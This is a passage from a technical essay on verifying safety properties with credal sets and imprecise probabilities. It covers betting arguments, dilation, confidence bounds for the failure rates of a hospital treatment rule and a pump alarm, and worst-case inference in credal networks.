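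The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the general argument to Jake Chandler and cites an example from climate science involving how long ice stays in a cloud and how fast it falls. It also reports Williamson's reply to a related problem, which is that the choice of description encodes some of our evidence. That reply is reasonable when the engineers have a reason for their choice, but they often have none.

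### Certified, refuted or undecided

A check against one distribution either passes or fails, but a check against a credal set has three possible outcomes. It certifies the property if the upper probability is at most the limit, refutes it if the lower probability exceeds the limit, and leaves it undecided otherwise.

At the hospital, the probability of an untreated severe case ranges from 0 to 0.05. The check therefore certifies the looser limit of 0.06 but leaves the strict limit of 0.04 undecided, because the rule meets the strict limit only at prevalences up to 0.08. If a survey at one clinic found a prevalence between 0.085 and 0.1, the lower probability would be 0.0425 and the check would refute the strict limit for that clinic.

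The hospital at least learns from an undecided result what it needs to find out, which here is whether the prevalence is above 0.08. Rocchi and colleagues acknowledge that bounds can be so broad that the conclusion is "I don't know". Removing distributions from the set may settle an undecided case in either direction but never overturns a certificate. A careless or dishonest analyst can therefore obtain a certificate by leaving out the distributions that would prevent one, and the certificate gives no assurance if the true distribution is one of those left out.

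### The case for imprecise beliefs

Someone verifying a system can treat a credal set as a list of candidates for the true distribution. Several philosophers make the stronger claim that even a perfectly rational person should not hold a single probability when evidence is weak. Elga (2010) quotes several of them in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* before arguing against them. Isaac Levi, for example, calls an exact judgement on such evidence "unwarranted and arbitrary". Peter Walley, whose 1991 book helped establish the term "imprecise probability", considers lack of information the most important source of imprecision.

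One argument for credal sets compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with a coin that nobody has ever tossed. A Bayesian might give both a probability of 0.5 for heads, although the evidence is very different. A credal set can give the first coin 0.5 and the second the range from 0 to 1. Defenders of exact probabilities reply that the difference shows up later, since one more toss would barely change the estimate for the first coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that this doesn't explain why someone might prefer to bet on the tested coin today. It also warns against using the width of a range to measure the amount of evidence, because two reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave a wide range too.

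Daniel Ellsberg's urn (1961) tests that preference. Of its 90 marbles, 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Each of four bets pays 1 if it wins and 0 otherwise.

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Probability of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | blue | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

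Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. If the three colours have probabilities r, b and y, the first preference requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r, so no single distribution can explain both. Some experiments have found this pattern to be less common than researchers usually assume. Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer a different explanation. They propose that people suspect whoever offers a bet can manipulate the odds, which an ordinary probabilistic model can represent.

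The maxmin rule, which Elga traces to Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) among others, chooses the option with the highest minimum expected utility over the credal set. It selects I over II and IV over III.

Maxmin can also reverse a hospital's choice. Suppose the alternative to the present treatment rule is to treat everyone with symptoms, and the hospital cares only about untreated severe cases. With a prevalence of 0.05 and a symptom rate of 0.6, the alternative leaves 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 of all patients severe and untreated, compared with 0.025 under the present rule. In the worst case, with a prevalence of 0.1 and a symptom rate of 0.4, it leaves 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, compared with 0.05. The hospital would therefore choose the alternative if it used the point estimate, but maxmin would lead it to keep the present rule, whose result does not depend on the symptom rate. A fair objection is that maxmin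 depends only on the worst member of the set, so the hospital would keep the present rule even if the alternative did better at almost every plausible symptom rate.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that imprecise probabilities cannot guide choice sensibly. He imagines offering someone two bets, one immediately after the other, on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain, so declining both is a mistake whatever one believes about H.

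Suppose the person's probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected gain is between −$5 and $12.50 for A, and between −$7.50 and $10 for B. Each bet looks optional on its own, and a rule that permits accepting or declining in such cases permits declining both. One could bet as if the probability were the midpoint, 0.45, but if the evidence is too thin to fix an exact probability, it is odd for it to fix exact betting odds. Elga also rejects rules that make the answer to B depend on the answer to A, because B's payoffs and the person's opinion of H are the same whether or not anyone offered A earlier, and by assumption she cares only about money.

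Levi accepts that declining both can be rational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that the argument's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and separately Sahlin and Weirich, point to a rule that forbids declining both. Elga, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument fails against maxmin. A person who expects to follow maxmin reasons backwards from the second choice. After accepting A, she would accept B, because the pair guarantees $5 and A alone has a worst expected gain of −$5. After declining A, she would also decline B and end with nothing. Since $5 is better than nothing, she accepts A and then B.

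The worst cases for the two bets occur at different probabilities of H, so the worst case for the pair is not the sum of the two. The same problem arises in verification if the hospital splits its bad event by symptoms. Untreated severe cases with symptoms have an upper probability of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, and those without symptoms have an upper probability of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03. The sum is 0.07, above the looser limit of 0.06, although the upper probability of the whole event is only 0.05. Adding upper probabilities is safe because the total is never too low, but it can prevent the analyst from certifying a property that holds.

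### Learning from a vacuous set

The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member and collect the results. Gong and Meng, in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, call this the generalised Bayes rule. Let h be the prior probability of a hypothesis, and suppose the evidence has probability p₁ if the hypothesis is true and p₂ if it is false. Then

P(hypothesis | evidence) = p₁h / (p₁h + p₂(1 − h))

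If p₁ and p₂ are both positive, this equals 0 at h = 0 and 1 at h = 1, and takes every value in between. So if h can be anything from 0 to 1, the posterior can too, however strong the evidence. A safety check that starts from such a set stays undecided at any limit below 1.

Walley responds, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that complete ignorance is a trivial state and we should not expect a model of it to be useful, but evidence can still narrow a nearly vacuous set. For instance, suppose the prior probability h of a hypothesis ranges from 0.01 to 0.99, and the evidence is 10,000 times more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The posterior probability then lies between about 0.99 and 1. Another proposal is to discard the members of the set that gave the evidence an extremely low probability. Both remedies work, but someone has to choose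 how nearly vacuous the set may be, or the probability below which members are discarded.

### Dilation

Evidence can also widen a range. Let X be a fair coin and Y a coin whose probability b of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and toss them independently. An observer sees neither coin but learns Z, which is whether they match. The probability of a match is 0.5b + 0.5(1 − b) = 0.5, and

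P(X is heads | match) = 0.5b / 0.5 = b
P(X is heads | no match) = 0.5(1 − b) / 0.5 = 1 − b

Before the observer learns Z, every distribution in the set gives heads on X a probability of 0.5. Afterwards, the probabilities range from 0 to 1, whichever value Z takes. This widening is called dilation. It happens because a match is strong evidence for heads if Y nearly always lands heads, and strong evidence for tails if Y nearly always lands tails.

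Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that dilation conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision. Suppose the observer is offered a bet that wins $11 if X is heads and loses $10 if it is tails. Without Z, the expected gain is $0.50, so a follower of maxmin accepts. After learning Z, her worst-case expected gain is −$10, so she declines. Knowing this in advance, she would pay up to $0.50 not to learn Z. Elga mentions this kind of behaviour as a drawback of maxmin.

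A different objection, from Roger White, is that an observer who knows her range will be 0 to 1 whatever she learns should have that range already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the sets she would have after a match and after a mismatch have the same range but are different sets. A member that moves to 0.9 after a match would move to 0.1 after a mismatch, and the average of the two is still 0.5. Giving all values of b equal weight would keep the probability of X at 0.5 throughout, but this requires assuming, without evidence, that Y is as likely to land heads as tails.

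Changing the update rule brings other problems. Gong and Meng compare three rules and find the generalised Bayes rule the most prone to dilation. However, it never produces what they call sure loss, in which a probability moves to the same side of its old range whatever the evidence. One of the other two rules can narrow a range that the other widens. Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* that no single operation deserves to be called "the" update for credal sets.

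### Safety claims conditioned on evidence

Dilation matters whenever a safety claim concerns cases with a particular piece of evidence. Suppose a pump's flow sensor reports either "flowing" or "blocked" and is wrong in exactly 1% of uses, and the safety property allows 2%. The check certifies the sensor. The manufacturer then adds a backup sensor with an unknown error rate b, whose errors are independent of the main sensor's, and a display that shows whether the two agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

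P(main sensor wrong | disagreement) = 0.01(1 − b) / (0.01(1 − b) + 0.99b)

If b can be anything from 0 to 1, this probability ranges from 0 to 1, and so does the probability after agreement. The certificate still holds over all uses, but the property is undecided once the display reading is known, whichever reading it is. A regulator who counts errors over all uses can therefore rely on the certificate, but a nurse who has just read the display can't use it to decide whether to trust the main sensor.

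Even rough knowledge of the backup sensor removes most of the difficulty. If b lies between 0.01 and 0.1, the probability that the main sensor is wrong is between about 0.0001 and 0.0011 after agreement, and between about 0.08 and 0.5 after disagreement. The check then certifies the main sensor after agreement and refutes the property after disagreement.

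## Building the set from data

The treatment example assumed its ranges. An analyst with records must compute them from counts, and different methods turn the same counts into very different sets. The pump's alarm is a good test case. It sounded in all 300 recorded faults, but its true failure rate is 0.005. With faults in 2% of uses, the pump meets its limit only if the alarm's failure rate is at most 0.0025.

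### Confidence intervals for one parameter

A confidence interval is a range computed by a rule whose output contains the true value for at least a fraction 1 − δ of all possible data sets, whatever that value is. This fraction is the rule's coverage. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) reviews such rules for statistical model checking, which verifies a system from sampled runs. Several popular rules don't meet this definition, including the Wald interval, which extends a multiple of the standard error on either side of the estimate and shrinks to the single point 0 for the alarm.

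The exact interval of Clopper and Pearson has the required coverage. Its upper limit is the highest failure rate at which a count as low as the observed one still has probability δ. The probability of no failures in 300 trials is (1 − θ)³⁰⁰, so at 95% confidence the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

This is a one-sided limit, which is enough when only a high failure rate is harmful. A two-sided interval allows an error of δ/2 at each end, which raises the upper limit to 0.0122. Because failures come in whole numbers, the coverage usually exceeds 1 − δ, so the name "exact" is slightly misleading.

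Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler formula. For an observed frequency p̂ in N trials, the one-sided limit is

p̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

which is 0.071 for the alarm, seven times the exact limit. The inequality holds for any bounded quantity, so it has to allow for the spread of an event that happens half of the time, while a rare event varies much less. If the alarm never failed in testing, the exact limit would fall to 0.0025 after 1,197 faults, and Hoeffding's after about 240,000. Meggendorfer and colleagues also recommend the Wilson interval with a continuity correction. In their experiments it was narrower than the exact interval for frequencies near one half, and the exact interval was narrower near 0 and 1, where most safety work takes place.

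A row with k values needs bounds on all k probabilities. An L1 ball bounds them jointly by limiting the sum of their absolute differences from the observed frequencies. By an inequality that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003, the true row lies within the distance

√((2/N) × ln((2ᵏ − 2)/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. No event's probability can differ from its observed frequency by more than half this distance. For a yes/no row, the result is the same as Hoeffding's two-sided interval, 0.078 for the alarm.

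With ten values and 300 cases, the ball allows any event's probability to rise by at most 0.129. Ten separate Hoeffding intervals, each with a tenth of δ, allow a single value's probability to rise by only 0.100, but they may allow the probability of an event made up of five values to rise by almost 0.50. The ball is therefore better for events that combine many values, whereas the intervals are better for a single rare value.

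### Likelihood regions

Another approach is to keep every parameter setting whose likelihood is at least a fraction α of the maximum. For the alarm, the likelihood is highest at θ = 0, and the relative likelihood of any other rate is (1 − θ)³⁰⁰. With α = 0.15, the region runs from 0 to 0.0063. When there are no failures, the region's upper end equals the exact one-sided limit with δ = α, so the confidence here is only 85%.

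By a theorem Samuel Wilks proved in 1938, the same threshold gives about 95% confidence in large samples for a single parameter well away from 0 and 1. With ten free parameters, the region contains all the true values in only about 4% of large samples. The lowest and highest values in the region of one quantity chosen in advance still enclose its true value about 95% of the time, but this no longer holds if an analyst checks many quantities or picks one after seeing the data.

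In 2012, Antonucci and colleagues used likelihood regions for classification. They believed their method was the first of its kind to work with any network graph. Their classifier considers every network that has the learned graph and a likelihood of at least 15% of the maximum. It rules out a class only if some other class is more probable in all of these networks, and returns the remaining classes.

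In a small example, three of eight records have a certain feature, two from class A and one from class B. For a new case with this feature, the best-fitting network gives odds of 2 to 1 for A. But networks that give even odds reach 84% of the maximum likelihood, and the odds given by networks in the region range from roughly 0.2 to 42. The classifier therefore returns both classes.

On seven data sets of 150 to 768 records, the method returned a single class for 81% to 100% of cases. For the undecided cases in data sets with more than two classes, it returned 58% of the classes on average, and the right one was among them 84% of the time. An ordinary network did worse on the undecided cases, so the method is useful for flagging doubtful ones, but the experiments did not test whether the regions contained the true parameters.

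If a feature value never occurs with a class in the data, the best-fitting network gives that combination a probability of zero, which can prevent the classifier from ruling out any class. Antonucci and colleagues solved this by adding the new case to the data with its class missing.

### Credible regions and the imprecise Dirichlet model

A 95% credible region contains 95% of the probability in a Bayesian posterior. If the prior gives equal weight to all failure rates, the alarm's upper limit is 0.0099, almost the same as the exact limit. If the prior instead counts as one imaginary fault, half detected and half missed, the limit is 0.0064.

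The second limit has 95% coverage only on average over rates drawn from that prior. If an alarm's true failure rate is 0.0065, 14% of samples of 300 faults contain no failures, and the limit computed from each of those samples is below the true rate. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid credible intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for the systems they study, but they accept such intervals where the prior is known.

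Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model (1996) avoids choosing a single prior. Where smoothing divides its s imaginary cases in one fixed way, Walley's model fixes only s and allows every division. Each division corresponds to a Dirichlet prior, the standard prior for a table row. For a value that occurs n times in N cases, the posterior averages range from

n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s)

Walley suggested setting s to 1 or 2, according to *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021). For the alarm, the upper bound is 0.0033 with s = 1 and 0.0066 with s = 2. The pump is undecided under either bound, although it had been certified using a smoothed estimate that added one imaginary fault, divided evenly. Rocchi and colleagues apply the formula to each row separately to build a credal network, which is a Bayesian network whose tables contain sets of distributions.

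In *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013) show why a range of priors can matter. They consider a system of four redundant components with 36 recorded failure events, none of which disabled all four. The expected share of events that disable all four is 0.001 under one standard prior and 0.025 under another. Walley's model with s = 2 gives a range from 0 to 0.053. They find values of s from 1 to 10 reasonable for this application, and s = 10 raises the upper bound to 0.22. The analyst can narrow the range by limiting how the prior divides the s imaginary cases.

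| Method | Upper bound for 0 failures in 300 | Meaning of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, one-sided 95% | 0.0099 | Falls below the true rate in at most 5% of data sets |
| Hoeffding, one-sided 95% | 0.071 | Same as above |
| L1 ball, 95% | 0.078 | Same as above, for the whole row |
| Likelihood region, α = 0.15 | 0.0063 | Highest rate with at least 15% of the maximum likelihood |
| Credible limit, uniform prior | 0.0099 | Has 95% of the posterior below it |
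| Credible limit, one imaginary fault | 0.0064 | Same as above, under another prior |
| Imprecise Dirichlet, s = 2 | 0.0066 | Highest posterior average over a set of priors |

The imprecise Dirichlet bound is below the exact confidence limit because it is a posterior mean, which does not include a confidence limit's margin for an unlucky sample. Under the most pessimistic prior in the set, the alarm's failure rate still has a 41% posterior probability of being above the bound of 0.0066.

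The difference is larger for common events. The width of the Dirichlet range is s/(N + s), which shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while sampling error shrinks only with 1/√N. For 300 tosses of a fair coin, the range with s = 2 contains the true probability of 0.5 in only about 14% of samples. The model is a reasonable way to show how much a prediction depends on the prior, but it can't replace a confidence interval in a safety guarantee.

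### One confidence level for the whole network

A network has many parameters, and a 95% interval for each one does not give 95% confidence in all of them together. The usual solution is to divide δ, the total allowed chance of error, among the intervals. By the union bound, the chance that at least one interval misses its parameter is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is δ.

With 100 parameters and an overall δ of 0.05, each interval may miss its parameter's true value with probability 0.0005. The exact limit for the alarm then rises from 0.0099 to 0.025, and with 10,000 parameters it would be 0.040. The limit grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the miss probability allowed for each interval.

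An analyst can narrow these intervals in several ways. A yes/no row needs only one interval, since its two probabilities sum to one. Meggendorfer and colleagues also use the independence of samples from different rows, which lets each of 100 rows miss with probability 0.000513 instead of 0.0005. Their rule of allocating none of δ to parameters that cannot affect the property is more useful. In the treatment example, the probability of an untreated severe case is half the prevalence at any symptom rate, so the analyst can allocate all of δ to the prevalence. This choice must be based on the network's structure, not on the data.

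Suppose the pump's fault rate and the alarm's failure rate are both unknown, and that in 15,000 uses there were 300 faults and the alarm sounded for every one. Splitting δ evenly between the two rates gives upper limits of about 0.0224 for the fault rate and 0.0122 for the alarm's failure rate, so the probability of an undetected fault is at most 0.00027. This bound is above the property's limit of 0.00005, so the check is undecided, although the pump had passed under the maximum-likelihood fit.

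If the manufacturer can observe undetected faults directly, seeing none in 15,000 uses gives an exact limit of 0.0002 without a network. A network is more useful when the data for its tables come from different sources. For example, the manufacturer can test the alarm on deliberately produced faults instead of waiting for them to occur.

### What the guarantee means

Let θ* be the true parameters and C the set computed from the data. If the intervals have the stated coverage and the network's graph is correct, then

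P(C contains θ*) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over the random data. Whenever C contains θ*, the worst-case probability of the bad event over C is at least its true probability. So with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the worst case bounds the true risk. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, prove this by the union bound for Markov decision processes, which model systems that move between states under chosen actions. The same argument works for Bayesian networks.

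A system that violates its limit has a probability of at most δ of receiving a certificate. Suppose δ = 0.05 and a thousand manufacturers submit pumps that all violate the limit. On average, as many as 50 could receive certificates, and all of those certificates would be wrong. The bound therefore does not mean that 95% of certified systems are safe.

The guarantee holds at once for every decision rule and property checked against the same set, so it also covers the bias from choosing the best-looking option. If a manufacturer tests ten alarm designs on 300 faults each and divides δ by ten, a design with no failures gets an upper limit of 0.0175 instead of 0.0099. That limit is valid even if the manufacturer picks the design because it had no failures.

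### Pooling counts

Sometimes several parameters must have the same value, for instance because pumps on four wards use the same alarm. Schnitzer and colleagues describe how to pool the counts for such parameters and compute one interval for all of them. This increases the sample and divides δ among fewer intervals. If each ward has 300 faults and no failures, four separate intervals have upper limits of 0.0145, while the pooled interval has an upper limit of 0.00249. With the fault rate fixed at 2%, the pooled data are enough to certify the pump.

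The certificate is valid only if the rates are equal. Suppose the alarms on one ward fail in 0.5% of faults because of poor maintenance, and those on the other three never fail. All 1,200 tests then have a 22% chance of succeeding, in which case the check certifies every ward, including the one whose alarms fail at twice the permitted rate. For parameters that are related but not equal, Schnitzer and colleagues project the intervals onto the quantities the parameters share.

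### Rows and outcomes without data

If a combination of parent values never occurs in the data, the records contain no information about its row. Schnitzer and colleagues assign it the interval from 0 to 1, and Walley's formula gives the same range when n and N are both 0. A likelihood region also keeps every value, because the row does not affect the likelihood.

Such a row can still be harmless, because it adds at most the probability of its parent combination to the probability of the bad event. If that combination occurs in one case in 8,000, the unknown row adds at most 0.000125. That is small compared with the hospital's limit of 0.04, but it exceeds the pump's limit of 0.00005. The pump's manufacturer would then need an expert's bound, a justified way to pool the row with others, or tests that deliberately create the combination.

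An outcome that has never occurred poses a similar problem. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coin tossed forever. The probability that it eventually lands heads is 1 if heads has any positive probability and 0 otherwise, and no finite run of tails can distinguish the two cases. But if we know that every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.01, 300 trials without a given outcome rule it out at 95% confidence, since the exact upper confidence limit on its probability is 0.0099.

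### Dependent and incomplete records

All these confidence intervals assume that the records are independent. Suppose the 300 faults come from 30 pumps with ten faults each, and each pump's alarm either always works or never does. The data then contain only 30 independent observations, and the exact limit is 0.095 instead of 0.0099.

Letting the results determine when to stop collecting data can also invalidate an interval. Suppose an alarm's failure rate is just above the permitted 0.0025. The manufacturer tests it on 1,197 faults and stops if there are no failures. After one failure, the manufacturer continues to about 1,900 faults, and after two, to about 2,520, because the exact 95% upper limit would again fall to 0.0025 at those points. This stopping rule raises the chance of wrongly certifying the alarm from 5% to about 9%.

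Kueffner and colleagues show that, if sampling can continue long enough, some stopping rules will with probability one end with an interval that excludes the true value. They found this error in six of seven earlier methods that alternate between sampling a system and checking it, and conclude that it invalidates those methods' correctness proofs. Their solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the true value however long sampling continues, so the analyst can stop at any time. Even with this correction, their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

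The formulas also need complete records. In the treatment example, nobody observes the strain. The expectation–maximisation algorithm gives expected counts, but these cannot replace real counts in an exact interval because they depend on the fitted model. If only a few entries are missing, the analyst can assume the worst about them. Suppose nobody recorded whether the alarm sounded in 6 of the 300 faults. Counting all six as failures gives a valid upper limit whatever the reason for the gaps, but raises it about fourfold, from 0.0099 to 0.039, even though only 2% of the entries are missing.

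### Data from another population

The guarantee applies only to the population that supplied the data, so a set built from the city's records is not guaranteed to contain the true parameters for a clinic in the second region, where the prevalence of s3 is 0.09. Even the wide interval from a small sample can miss that value. With 100 city patients, one of them with s3, the exact two-sided interval runs from about 0.0003 to 0.054. To cover the new clinic, the hospital has to obtain records from that region or widen the set on other grounds.

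## Worst-case probabilities in a Bayesian network with uncertain parameters

Once every table row has a credal set, verification becomes an optimisation problem. The analyst has to find which of the networks allowed by the sets makes the bad event most probable.

### Credal networks and the strong extension

A credal network keeps the graph of a Bayesian network but gives each table row (one combination of parent values) its own credal set. For a yes/no variable, the set is an interval of probabilities. In the treatment network, the symptom row for s3 has the interval from 0.4 to 0.8, each test row has a single value, and the prevalence table allows every distribution that gives s3 a probability of at most 0.1.

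The rows alone do not determine which joint distributions are possible, so Wijk and colleagues make the usual choice, the strong extension. Picking one distribution from each row's set, with no regard to the picks in other rows, gives an ordinary Bayesian network with the given graph, whose joint distribution is the product of its entries. The strong extension contains the joint distributions of all such networks and all mixtures of them. Mixtures never extend the range of an event's probability, so the worst case over the strong extension is the worst case over these networks. This suits an analyst who thinks that one exact network describes the clinic but doesn't know its parameters.

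### Epistemic irrelevance

A weaker reading of the graph gives a different answer from the strong extension. Suppose the hospital is also unsure about the test, and knows only that s3 patients test positive with a probability r between 0.4 and 0.6. If v is their symptom rate, the rule withholds treatment from a share r(1 − v) + (1 − r)v of these patients. Under the strong extension, this share is at most 0.56, at r = 0.4 and v = 0.8. With a prevalence of 0.1, the worst-case probability of an untreated severe case is 0.056.

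Under epistemic irrelevance, learning the test result must leave the range for symptoms as it was, and learning the symptoms must leave the range for the test as it was. The probabilities themselves may move within those ranges. This permits the following distribution:

| s3 patients | Symptoms | No symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 20% | 30% |
| Negative test | 30% | 20% |

The symptom rate is 0.4 after a positive test and 0.6 after a negative one, and the rate of positive tests is 0.4 with symptoms and 0.6 without. All four numbers are within their ranges, but test and symptoms now disagree in 60% of s3 patients, and the worst case rises to 0.060. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) gives a similar example with two yes/no variables, each equal to 0 with probability between 0.4 and 0.5. The lower probability that they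 are equal is 1/2 under the strong extension and 5/11 under epistemic irrelevance.

The epistemic set contains the strong extension, so its upper probability is at least as high. It also covers some dependence that the graph omits, but only if the probabilities stay within their ranges. It does not cover the earlier example of a missing arrow, where only 20% of s3 patients with symptoms tested positive, which is outside the range for r. If the hospital keeps the test's original exact value of 0.5, that value cannot vary, and both readings give the same worst case.

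*Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) recommends the weaker reading partly because it makes some otherwise intractable calculations efficient. It also concedes that the bounds may be too conservative for practical use.

### Rows that depend on one another

Both readings usually treat the rows of a table as unrelated, which is unrealistic if one unknown affects several rows. Suppose the hospital is unsure about symptom rates only because it doesn't know how strictly a new clinic defines a symptom. The clinic's definition shifts the rate for every strain by the same amount d, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and is higher for looser definitions.

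In this example, the bad event is unnecessary treatment, and s1 and s2 each account for 47.5% of patients. The rule treats s1 patients with probability 0.23 + 0.9d and s2 patients with probability 0.23 − 0.9d. The changes cancel, so the probability of unnecessary treatment is about 0.22 for every d. If each row can vary separately, the worst case combines the highest symptom rate for s1 with the lowest for s2, and the probability rises to about 0.30.

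Ignoring a real connection between rows is therefore safe but can make the bound too high to be useful. Assuming a connection that does not exist can produce a false certificate, as with the pooled alarm counts.

To represent such connections, an analyst can list complete tables for a variable instead of giving a set of distributions for each row. Mauá and Cozman's survey *Thirty years of credal networks* (2020) notes that unrelated rows can also be rewritten as such a list, but that the list may be exponentially longer.

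### The polynomial and its corners

For an event e, the worst-case probability under the strong extension is

max Σ θ(v₁ | u₁) × θ(v₂ | u₂) × … × θ(vₙ | uₙ)

where the sum runs over the complete outcomes in which e happens, and the maximum runs over all choices of one distribution from each row's set. No product contains two entries from the same row. If we fix every row but one, the sum is therefore a linear function of the remaining row. A polynomial with this property is multilinear.

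Some combination of extreme points attains the maximum probability of e. In any network, if all rows except the first are held fixed, the probability of e is linear in the first row, so some extreme point of that row's set makes e at least as probable. Replacing the first row with that point, and then doing the same for each remaining row in turn, puts every row at an extreme point without lowering the probability of e.

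This makes an infinite search finite, but the number of combinations can still be enormous. The prevalence set in the treatment network has four extreme points and each of the three symptom intervals has two, which makes 4 × 2³ = 32 combinations. A network of twenty yes/no variables with 160 uncertain rows has 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸. A single row can also have many extreme points. If a variable has ten values and the only constraint is that no value has a probability above 0.2, its set has 252 extreme points.

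We also can't generally choose the best extreme point for each row separately. In the example with an uncertain test, a high symptom rate makes disagreement more likely if r is below 0.5 and less likely if r is above 0.5.

### The treatment example solved exactly

With the original exact test, and with π for the prevalence of s3, the polynomial to maximise is

π × 0.5 × (1 − v) + π × 0.5 × v

As before, v cancels and leaves 0.5π, so the worst case is 0.05, at π = 0.1. The rule therefore meets the limit of 0.06 in every allowed network, but exceeds the limit of 0.04 in some.

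The cancellation requires v to have the same value in both terms. A method that picks the worst v for each term separately gives the looser bound of 0.07 found earlier by adding upper probabilities. The circuit bounds in the next section are loose for the same reason.

### Computational complexity

Mauá and Cozman report that deciding whether an upper probability exceeds a given number is NP^PP-complete for the strong extension. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check quickly. PP is a class of counting problems that includes deciding whether an event's probability in an ordinary Bayesian network exceeds a given number. The upper-probability problem involves both, since an algorithm searches for the best combination of extreme points and checking each combination requires solving a counting problem.

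The difficulty depends on the graph. A polytree is a graph with at most one path between any two variables, ignoring the directions of the arrows. A tree is a polytree in which no variable has more than one parent. The survey and the 2013 paper together give these results, which allow for queries that condition on evidence:

| Graph | Strong extension | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of hidden states with one observation each, query about the last state | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
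| Tree | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Polytree | NP-hard, but polynomial time if all variables are yes/no | NP-hard |
| Any graph | NP^PP-complete | NP^PP-hard |

With exact parameters, inference takes polynomial time in all the graphs above the last row. Under the strong extension, inference is already hard in trees when variables have three values. According to Mauá and Cozman, the first proofs, from 2003 and 2004, were sketchy and sometimes flawed, and a thorough analysis followed in 2005.

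Adding a decision function often takes a network out of the easy classes. In the treatment network, the strain influences the test and the symptoms, and both influence the treatment, so there are two paths from strain to treatment. The same happens whenever a decision function takes as input two variables with a common cause.

### Exact algorithms

The 2U algorithm, which Fagiuoli and Zaffalon published in 1998, handles polytrees of yes/no variables. It adapts a method for ordinary Bayesian networks in which each variable sends its neighbours a message that summarises its part of the graph. Uncertain parameters produce a set of possible messages, but a single number describes each message for a yes/no variable, so 2U needs to send only the lowest and highest values.

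For example, suppose a pump's filter is clogged in 10% to 20% of uses. Faults occur in 30% to 50% of uses with a clogged filter and in 1% to 2% with a clean one. The probability of a fault then ranges from

0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.039 to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.116

and the algorithm passes these two numbers on. In a polytree, messages that arrive from different neighbours depend on different rows, so the algorithm can optimise them separately. With three-valued variables, the possible messages form a region instead of an interval, and the region can gain corners at each step. In graphs with loops, one can keep passing the messages round until they settle, but the result is then only an approximation.

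Credal variable elimination works on any graph. Ordinary variable elimination sums out one variable at a time and stores each partial result as a table. The credal version stores a set of candidates instead, each corresponding to a combination of extreme points. Each candidate has two tables, one used to compute the probability that the event occurs and the other the probability that it does not. The algorithm discards a candidate if another has entries at least as high everywhere in the first table and no higher anywhere in the second. The highest probability among the candidates left at the end is the exact maximum.

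The number of candidates can still grow exponentially. Wijk and colleagues tried the exact method on 960 queries over 377 small and medium-sized networks. It solved 768 of them, taking about 0.6 seconds on average, and ran out of memory (16 GB) on the other 192. It also ran out of memory on a medical network with 70 variables, even without a decision function.

A variant also discards candidates that are only slightly better than another, and guarantees an error below a chosen ε. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the network and in 1/ε if the number of values per variable and the graph's treewidth (a measure of how far it is from a tree) are bounded. Mauá and Cozman report that it performs about as well as the exact version in practice, because the polynomial has large constants.

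A general optimisation program that uses branch and bound can also maximise the polynomial. The program splits the set of possible parameter values into regions and solves an easier problem for each to get an upper bound on the probability there. It discards regions whose bound is below the highest probability found so far. If it stops early, the highest bound among the remaining regions is still an upper bound on the worst-case probability. Mauá and Cozman describe such programs as slow and prone to numerical instability.

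### Why a search cannot certify

Many faster methods look for a bad network without proving that no worse one exists. ApproxLP, a leading example, starts from some network in the set, fixes the tables of all variables but one, and uses linear programming to find the worst rows for the remaining variable. It repeats this with other variables until no such change raises the probability.

In the hospital example with an uncertain test, the true worst case is 0.056. Suppose the prevalence is already at 0.1 and the search starts from r = 0.6. The worst symptom rate for that r is v = 0.4, which gives a probability of 0.052. The worst r for v = 0.4 is again 0.6, so the search stops at 0.052. To reach 0.056, it would have to change both parameters at once, because changing either one alone lowers the probability. A search that starts from r = 0.4 finds the true worst case.

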